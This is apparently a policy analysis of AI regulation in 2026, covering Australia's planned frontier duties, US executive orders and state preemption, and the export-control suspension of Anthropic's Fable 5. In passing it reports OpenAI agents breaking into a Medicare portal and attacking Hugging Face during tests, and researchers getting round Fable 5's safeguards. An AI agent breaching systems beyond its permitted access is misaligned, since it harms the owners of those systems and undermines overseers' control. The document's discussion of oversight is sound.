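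The first duty could give the Australian law an advantage over the EU's, because it is disputed whether the EU law covers unreleased models. Australia proposes to regulate any frontier company that operates there, at every stage of development. If the final text keeps that wording, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the agent in the Medicare portal was never for sale. A breach would still be hard to prove if the records and staff were in California.

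None of the six duties clearly lets the regulator block a release or a training run. A ban on operating in Australia might have that effect, but the government has not said whether the regulator could impose one. Albanese's remarks at the announcement suggest he does not want to slow development. "You can't turn it off and pretend it isn't happening", he said, adding that Australia could shape AI in its own interest (The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026)). He also called Australia a "first mover", although the EU's reporting duties had already applied for more than a year.

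On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident. One is to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it had developed behaved harmfully and it had not taken reasonable steps to stop that (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Government sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken existing Australian law, according to ABC reporting relayed by The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* (2026). The new offence would fill that gap because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. It would also frighten companies more than a fine, but a court would first have to decide which steps were reasonable in a field with hardly any settled practice.

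The committee published its final report, with 46 recommendations, around the beginning of December. It recommends embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", as Amodei proposed in September, and suggests that companies training abroad could meet the requirement through the network of national AI safety institutes. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that another recommendation would stop regulators from penalising a company using what it is forced to report about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise the company on other evidence.

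That protection is probably worth having. In Australia, the developer held nearly all the evidence, and a company that expects to be convicted on the basis of its own report has a strong motive not to look too closely at its records. But a careless developer might escape punishment by reporting promptly, unless the regulator has enough skilled staff to build a separate case. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked "Where are those people?" in response to the government's plan.

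Independent MP Andrew Gee introduced a stronger bill on September 7. It would require that certain advanced systems can be shut down, let the government intervene in serious cases, and pause the construction of new AI data centres. Parliament had not scheduled further debate on the bill when the Cowra Guardian described it in *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026).

| Government | Instrument in early December 2026 | Before release | After release | Who can stop a model | Position on the 2026 calls |
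|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Voluntary agreements with AISI; no frontier AI statute | Developers may give AISI early access | No AI-specific duty to report | The developer; a Commons committee wants a regulator with this power | Developers should not release what they cannot control |
| China | Binding rules on public generative AI services | Security assessment and filing with the CAC | Remove illegal content, correct the model, report to the authorities | The CAC can refuse or suspend a public service; the rules do not cover training | Criticised "fearmongering" and rivalry; called for open, inclusive development |
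| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Risk assessment and reduction above 10²⁶ operations, if two other conditions are met; no approval | Monitor and respond to incidents, send results to the ministry | The minister can order a company to stop a breach; fine of up to 30 million won | No prominent statement |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | General duty to cooperate with the government | The government may investigate harm and give advice | Nobody, under this Act | No prominent statement |
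| Australia | No AI statute yet; bill planned for 2027 | Proposed: security controls, risk management, independent evaluation | Proposed: rapid incident reports, with penalties | No clear power announced | Shape AI in the national interest, since nobody can "turn it off" |

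## How long executive orders last, and what they cannot do

Australia will not have its planned statute before 2027, while President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks after he withdrew the first draft. The next president could revoke the order just as quickly.

### Where an order gets its force

A president's authority to issue an executive order comes either from the Constitution, which puts the president in charge of the executive branch, or from a statute in which Congress delegates power to the president. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that neither the Constitution nor any statute authorized the order, and the companies got their mills back.

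Federal agencies have to follow the president's lawful instructions, but an AI company has to follow them only if a statute gives the president power over what the company is doing.

A president can't create a crime by order, because only Congress can define federal crimes. Congress can make it a crime to disobey certain presidential orders, as it has done for economic sanctions, but the punishment comes from the statute. A president also can't spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so Executive Order 14409 had to rely on agencies' existing budgets.

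The Constitution places itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but it does not mention presidential instructions. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas was not bound by a memorandum in which President George W. Bush told state courts to obey an international court's ruling on 51 Mexican prisoners. A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation, but only in a field that Congress has entrusted to it.

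### Executive Order 14365 and the state AI laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to put the moratorium into a defence bill also failed (Moriarty 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (full text in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

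The order does not strike down any state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts it with airline deregulation, where Congress barred the states from regulating fares and routes. Trump instead told several agencies to use lawsuits, federal money and their regulatory powers against the states, and asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress.

**Lawsuits.** The Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force by memo in January 2026 (CBS News, *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*). Its first known target was Colorado's SB24-205, which required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, arguing that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change its Grok model's output. The department joined the case two weeks later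 (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). It claimed that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination.

Both arguments rest on the Constitution and would have been just as strong without the executive order. No court ruled on either, because on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

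This is the best result that can be credited to the order, though Colorado had already postponed the law once and might have rewritten it anyway. It also set no precedent against other states. California's and New York's frontier laws are about safety disclosures, so the equal-protection argument would barely apply to them. The order also directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment, which suggests a more relevant argument. If a court accepted that argument against a safety-reporting requirement, the ruling could also endanger a federal reporting law.

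Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could lose part of the funding from a $42.45 billion broadband programme. About $21 billion remains after the first round of construction plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). The Commerce Department had to publish a list of these laws by March 11, 2026, but the list was still stalled in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026).

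In September the broadband agency offered some of the money for more construction and again delayed its guidance on other uses. That guidance has to name the excluded states. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that six senators, two of them Republicans, complained about the delay. New Hampshire alone was waiting for nearly $200 million. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FBA, Benton Pleased By New BEAD Round, Electric Co-ops Want ‘Course Correction’* (2026), the agency first wanted a better idea of what the new construction would cost, so the guidance may not appear before spring 2027. The delay has so far kept this money from every state, whatever its AI laws.

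A court might reject even a finished list, because Congress set the programme's conditions and the order excludes states only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt state laws. The commission's deadline was 90 days after the Commerce Department's list, but there was no list, so the deadline never took effect. The commission would also have to show that Congress gave it authority over AI models. That authority is doubtful because the agency regulates communications.

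The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had until March 11 to explain when its ban on deceiving consumers overrides state laws that make a model alter truthful answers. It published a proposed policy statement on July 1, almost four months late. The FTC argues that a developer deceives its customers if it secretly trains a model to give ideologically distorted answers, even if a state law pushed it to do so. According to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), the statement would create no new legal obligations by itself. The statement's main example was the Colorado law that Polis had replaced seven weeks earlier.

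Moriarty finds hardly any argument for preemption in the statement, but does find a fairly aggressive theory of the FTC's own power over AI companies. An order meant to reduce regulation may therefore have produced a new justification for it. EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. At the end of November, the statement was still a proposal.

On March 20 the White House published a four-page framework asking Congress for a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the House's June discussion draft, which proposed a three-year freeze on state laws. The debate has moved away from the president's position. The FRONTIER Act would override less state law than the House draft, and Trahan's proposed floor would override less still.

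### What the states did

States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025 (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, although ten of the other 21 were still in session. Many of the new laws dealt with child safety and data centres, subjects that the order had told the president's advisers to leave to the states.

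The order may have caused some of this change, but the evidence that its funding threat deterred states is weak, because it depends on how California is counted. States that had passed AI laws stood to get an average of $742 million from the broadband programme, compared with $921 million for those that hadn't, which would fit a deterrent effect. But California had a large allocation and was widely expected to legislate later in the year. Counting it among the states that legislate changes the averages to $874 million and $780 million, which reverses the pattern.

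Direct political pressure worked better in Utah, where Doug Fiefia's bill failed after the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader. Such pressure doesn't require an executive order, but it works only on politicians who care what the president thinks.

The dispute over preemption has therefore returned to Congress. At the December panel, Schruers of CCIA said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective", and that companies want one consistent standard. Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Keith reports that he would leave direct clashes to ordinary conflict preemption, under which federal law generally prevails when a company cannot obey both laws or the state law obstructs what Congress intended. Congress would have to pass a statute to adopt either proposal.

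### Changing a word by order

Executive Order 14434, signed on September 29, 2026, requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. This is well within a president's power because it concerns how his subordinates write. NIST promptly announced that it was updating its communications.

The order can't change the definition of AI in federal law, which covers any "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Congress enacted that definition in January 2021 in a defence bill passed over Trump's veto. The definition has outlasted several executive orders on AI, and Trump's own orders rely on it.

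Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order imposes no duties on companies and has no penalties. Trump wrote on October 8 that the White House considers people "THE ENEMY" if they still use the old term, but he named no consequence. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition and matching changes to other laws. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, some statutes might no longer cover products they cover today.

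### Executive Order 14110, from signature to revocation

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Trump revoked it 448 days later, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation was one line in a list of 78 orders and memoranda.

The order's products had very different fates:

| Product | Start | What happened after the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs, under the Defense Production Act | January 2024 | Lapsed with the order |
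| Proposed rule requiring quarterly reports | September 2024 | Never became final |
| Testing institute at NIST | November 2023 | Continued under new names |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | August 2024 | Outlived the order; the institute was signing new agreements in 2026 |

The reporting duty was the only one of the four in force that compelled companies to do anything. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Biden used it to make developers tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected their model weights and the results of safety tests. Revoking the order removed the instruction to use the Act this way but did not repeal the Act itself.

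The proposed rule would have made regular reporting harder to end. A final regulation stays in force until the agency repeals it, which normally requires a public procedure, and opponents can challenge the repeal in court. The Commerce Department published its proposal less than two months before the 2024 election and ran out of time to finalize it.

Revoking the order did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under it. Three days later, Trump signed another order telling officials to review those actions and "suspend, revise, or rescind" any that obstructed his policy, as far as the law allowed (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*). The testing institute was therefore open to review, but officials kept it.

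The institute survived partly because it belongs to NIST, which existed long before the order and which Congress had given work on AI in the same 2021 law that defines the term. No statute required the institute itself, so a Commerce Secretary could have closed it. Instead, Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a mission closer to the new administration's priorities. The testing agreements survived because the companies had signed them willingly and got free expert testing, while the government got access to unreleased models.

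Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, but the parts that survived required nothing of companies that didn't want to take part. That is discouraging for anyone who wants an executive order to restrain a developer. Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 also has a fair chance of outliving the Trump administration, because a successor would have little to object to.

The Congressional Research Service points out that some of the tasks in the June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. Between the two orders, the federal government went 498 days with neither in force, longer than Biden's had lasted. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations outlasted Biden's order because California and New York use it in their statutes, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act use the same figure.

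### How often presidents revoke orders

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), by the political scientist Sharece Thrower, examines how political conditions, at signing and afterwards, affected the survival of executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013. An order was more likely to be revoked when the president in office was ideologically distant from the one who had signed it.

Her result fits Executive Order 14110 and is a reason not to judge an AI order by the average order. Many executive orders deal with routine administration that no later president has reason to undo. An order on a subject that divides the parties is much more likely to be revoked. On his first day, Trump revoked 67 of Biden's 162 executive orders, about 41 percent.

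A new president may revoke an executive order even if he shares its aims. Six days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141 to speed up the building of AI data centres. Trump also wanted more data centres, but he revoked the order 190 days after Biden signed it and replaced it with his own.

Agencies are also less permanent than they look. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that about 62 percent of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the end of that period. A testing institute without its own statute may not last any longer.

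### Statutes that legislatures delayed or weakened

Political change can threaten statutes as well as executive orders, although repealing a statute requires Congress to pass another one, while a president can revoke an order alone. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. It found that Congress often ended or restructured programmes, and was more likely to do so when its party composition had changed a lot since it created them.

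The EU's AI Act, Colorado's law and New York's RAISE Act all changed before their main duties took effect.

The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, through an amending law known as the Omnibus. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus entered into force on July 27 and moved the date to December 2, 2027. It also delayed similar duties for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The timetable for frontier-model duties did not change, and the Omnibus added bans on AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. Passing the Omnibus took about eight months from the Commission's proposal and required the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments, whereas Trump ended Biden's executive order in an afternoon.

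Unlike Biden's order, Colorado's law was replaced before its original duties applied. Polis signed it in May 2024 with a start date of February 1, 2026, and the legislature then moved the date to June 30. The replacement came 47 days before the new start date.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after obtaining an agreement to amend it. The final version cut both maximum fines by 90%, dropped the bar on release, and added an oversight office. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the law with the California and Illinois transparency laws.

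A statute seems most vulnerable between its passage and its start date, when companies can still avoid the cost of complying and nobody has yet benefited from the law enough to defend it. In California, SB 53's duties began only three months after Newsom signed it. If a legislature gives companies two years to prepare, they can also use that time to lobby. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors should worry about this, because their bill delays compulsory outside verification for so long.

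A statute can also weaken without being amended. If Congress assigns enforcement to a presidential appointee, a president who opposes the law can appoint someone who does little to enforce it. Weakening a statute this way is harder when state attorneys general can also sue, as the FRONTIER Act allows to a limited extent.

### What durability costs

The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, more than 18 months after New York's legislature approved it. At the rate Epoch AI's researchers estimated, a developer could by then match a 10²⁶-operation model with about a fifth of the computation, so the threshold would have lost much of its meaning before any company files a report.

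Durability matters even more for preemption. Fiefia argued against a three-year freeze on state laws, telling the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act's original section 9 would have no end date. If Congress overlooked a new danger in the subjects that section covers, the states could do little about it. A federal floor carries less of this risk because states could still respond.

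A statute that lets an agency revise the technical thresholds has to give the agency clear instructions, because in 2024 courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. An expiry date, like the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, is another way to keep a statute current. It forces Congress to reconsider the law, but it also lets opponents end it by doing nothing.

An executive order avoids most of these problems, but it depends on one person. In early May 2026, the administration was reportedly considering a rule requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain models. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett publicly compared the idea to drug approval, National Law Review reports. The order Trump signed on June 2 disclaimed any such requirement.

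The next president takes office in January 2029. Developers are asking for a slowdown well before then, so for their purposes the risk that a successor revokes an order matters less than the risk that Trump changes his mind.

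## Whether existing powers can already stop a model

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreign nationals use two of its models. Within hours, the company switched both off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The episode is also the best evidence for Trump's claim that the government already has "tremendous" power over AI companies.

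### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people using it for hacking or for sensitive biological questions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months before the launch, the company had considered this class of model too disruptive for general release.

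The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

In the government's account, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify weaknesses in software. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. A White House official said that officials checked it with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information but made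 no commitment, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision" (The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a summary of press reports).

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, was harsher, saying that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or pull the model, and that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". But according to InfoQ (2026), he also wrote that the administration wanted Fable back in general release "as soon as possible". The two accounts of the talks are compatible, since officials who believe a model is dangerous may well hear a request for more time as a refusal.

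Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known weaknesses.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness. The first statement had left this out. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

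Anthropic ran those tests on its own product, but it had some outside support from more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, who asked Commerce to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This suggests that the government was divided over the evidence, although the public has only Anthropic's account of what CAISI concluded.

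Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to Claude, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. That suggests it was probably sincere in raising the alarm, but it doesn't establish how serious the fault was.

### The terms of return

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access in two stages. On June 26, he let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and the permission extended to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list covered more than 100 American organisations and government agencies, according to Mail.ru's *Власти США полностью разблокировали доступ к ИИ-моделям Anthropic*, which cites CNBC. On June 30, he withdrew the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

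By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

A dispute over one bypass led to officials having a role in the release of Anthropic's future models. In a June 30 letter, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help them, and set aside computing power for their research.

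Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. For those 18 days, Fable 5 was in practice subject to licensing, although Congress had not created a licensing system for AI models.

### How one letter can bind one company

The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the regulations. Most of them apply to anyone who exports a listed item.

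The regulations also let BIS "inform" one company, by private letter, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS doesn't have to consult the public first. The requirement binds the company immediately, and violating it carries civil and criminal penalties. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. But a ban on every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

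Bloomberg published the letter four days after Anthropic received it. The letter cites a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might end up with military intelligence services. The requirement was to last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

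Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the choice of regulation was strange. The regulation concerns a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter also covered Canadians and Japanese. Commerce would find this hard to defend as a way to stop a Chinese spy from using a Canadian customer's account, because the spy might just as well use an American's, and the letter did not restrict American customers.

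### Why a chat might count as an export

If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer from India, US law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export, because she could take the knowledge home. The rule doesn't apply if she is a US citizen or permanent resident.

This makes sense for blueprints, but it is less clear that someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives any controlled technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers what the government might be controlling.

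The model's weights are the easiest case for control, since anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. But Anthropic keeps the weights on its servers and never gives them to customers, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the fault.

The government might instead treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool could therefore count as technology. This theory fits the stated danger best, but the letter restricted the models as a whole rather than any kind of answer.

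Access itself is the weakest basis for applying export law. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a "release" of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the law already covered them.

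Commerce's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. An engineer can do this with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule exempts object code. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat a controlled release.

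Other lawyers view the government's position more favorably. Rozenshtein thought its authority at least plausible. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls the government's case "persuasive", reasoning that officials who fear a leak of dangerous capabilities should stop it first and settle the technical argument later. That is a good reason to act quickly, but it assumes that using the model transfers controlled technology, which is the point in dispute.

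The administration had also given up a firmer basis for part of the order when Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of advanced models on the control list. Commerce said the rule would have stifled American innovation.

### What a court could review

A company that thinks a federal agency has acted unreasonably normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or badly explained. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from such review. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or went beyond what Congress allowed, but the second argument is hard to win. FedEx made that argument against Commerce's rules on carriers' liability and lost in 2022, when the federal appeals court in Washington held that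 it would step in only if the agency had plainly exceeded its powers.

So Anthropic might have had the better reading of the regulations and still lost. It complied with the directive and negotiated.

One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The American company, which makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. Legion argued that no export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

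Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left no order for a judge to suspend. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if disputes of that kind always end too soon for a ruling, but the plaintiff has to show that it could reasonably expect the same treatment again. An export directive can therefore take a model away from hundreds of millions of people and end before any court examines it.

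### Executive Order 14409 gave no protection

The directive did not breach the June 2 order. Section 3(c) disclaims licensing only under that section, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, such as the 2018 Act. Even a breach would not have helped Anthropic in court because, under the text published in the Federal Register, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

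A developer that read section 3(c) as a promise that it would not need government clearance would still have reason to feel misled. The timing made this worse because the classified cyber benchmark was not due until August 1, which left no agreed test in June of whether the bypass gave attackers anything new.

In the weeks before launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Developers gain less from voluntary testing if a later discovery can still lead to a shutdown within days, though officials can hardly promise to ignore what testers missed.

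### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5.6 in late June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The government asked it to delay the full release, and OpenAI at first gave the model only to a small group of partners that officials had vetted. The company warned that this "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

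Officials asked OpenAI for much the same trusted-partner arrangement that the June order envisaged, and got it more than a month before the framework was due. OpenAI had just seen what happened to a rival that did not agree quickly enough, which probably influenced it more than the polite request did.

An informal request is even harder to challenge than a letter, because it cites no statute and a company that agrees to it has nothing to appeal. A start-up that couldn't get GPT-5.6 because it was not on the list would struggle to find a decision to contest.

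### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The government had already used another existing power against Anthropic when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

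Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. One defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On August 27 a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under that statute, reasoning that a supplier that openly enforces the limits in its contract is not an adversary. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the judge also found the department had violated the company's right to free speech.

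The other statute covers "any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, because the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's views on AI safety. They also held that a hearing after the ban was enough, given the need to act fast.

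Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it, and warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. Her reading seems to fit a statute about sabotage better, because under the majority's reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests is also manipulating it.

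Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

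The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk is a purchasing decision and does not keep any model off the market. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the designation does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government. The appeals court observed that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might not have survived.

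This case matters to the debate over slowing AI mainly because the Pentagon punished a developer for putting too many limits on its model. A power that can be used this way may discourage the caution that Amodei and others want governments to require.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC's investigation of leading AI companies, which became public in September, is based on a 1914 law that bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Applying that law requires no new theory of what an export is. If a company tells the public that its test agents can't reach the internet, and they can, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The break-in at Hugging Face would be harder to classify as unfair, because it hurt another company and did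 little damage.

The agency can order companies to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, so it may discover things that voluntary reports leave out. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act. Instead, it usually negotiates a settlement and can seek heavy penalties if the company violates the settlement.

In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The FTC's privacy settlements often last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. A similar settlement with an AI developer could require independent checks on how the company isolates its agents during tests, and it would stay in force after the president who appointed the FTC's chair left office.

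But the company would first have to break an existing rule, and the remedy would have to relate to that violation. A developer that honestly announced it was automating its research as fast as it could would not be breaking a rule against deception.

### What these powers reach

| Power | What officials can cut off or punish | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Export directive | Foreign nationals' access to a model, including employees' | Use by Americans; training by American staff |
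| Informal request | Whatever the company agrees to give up | Anything, if the company refuses and accepts the risk |
| Supply-chain designation | Sales to the Defense Department and use in its contractors' defence work | Sales to everybody else |
| FTC enforcement | False claims and unfair practices | Dangerous work that the company describes truthfully |

The June shutdown was total only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans apart from its other users. The letter did not require the company to cut off Americans, and a developer that checked its customers' passports could have kept serving them. If companies build such checks to prepare for the next directive, export law will become a less effective way to shut down a model.

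None of these powers limits how fast a company may train new models. During the suspension, Anthropic's American employees could still lawfully use Mythos 5 to help build its successor. The ban on foreign employees could have slowed that work if it had lasted, since AI laboratories depend heavily on foreign researchers. But the ban applied by nationality, so it might have excluded safety researchers as readily as anyone else.

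The powers also had no effect on the next serious incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model, less than two weeks after Fable 5 came back. The Biden administration applied the Defense Production Act more directly to training, but only to make developers report what they were doing.

### Speed against published rules

The argument for relying on existing powers is that they worked quickly. Officials learned of a possible danger and had the model offline three days after its launch. They also reversed themselves quickly, whereas a contested suspension under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act could take up to 40 days to decide, more than twice as long as Anthropic waited. If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks believed, delaying action to consult the public would have been indefensible.

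The same letter would have worked just as quickly if officials had been wrong, and nobody outside the government could have made them show their evidence. Anthropic argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no company could release a new model, because testers can find some way around any safeguard now in use. That is right as a general rule, whatever the facts about Fable 5. Commerce needed a standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify a recall, but it did not publish one.

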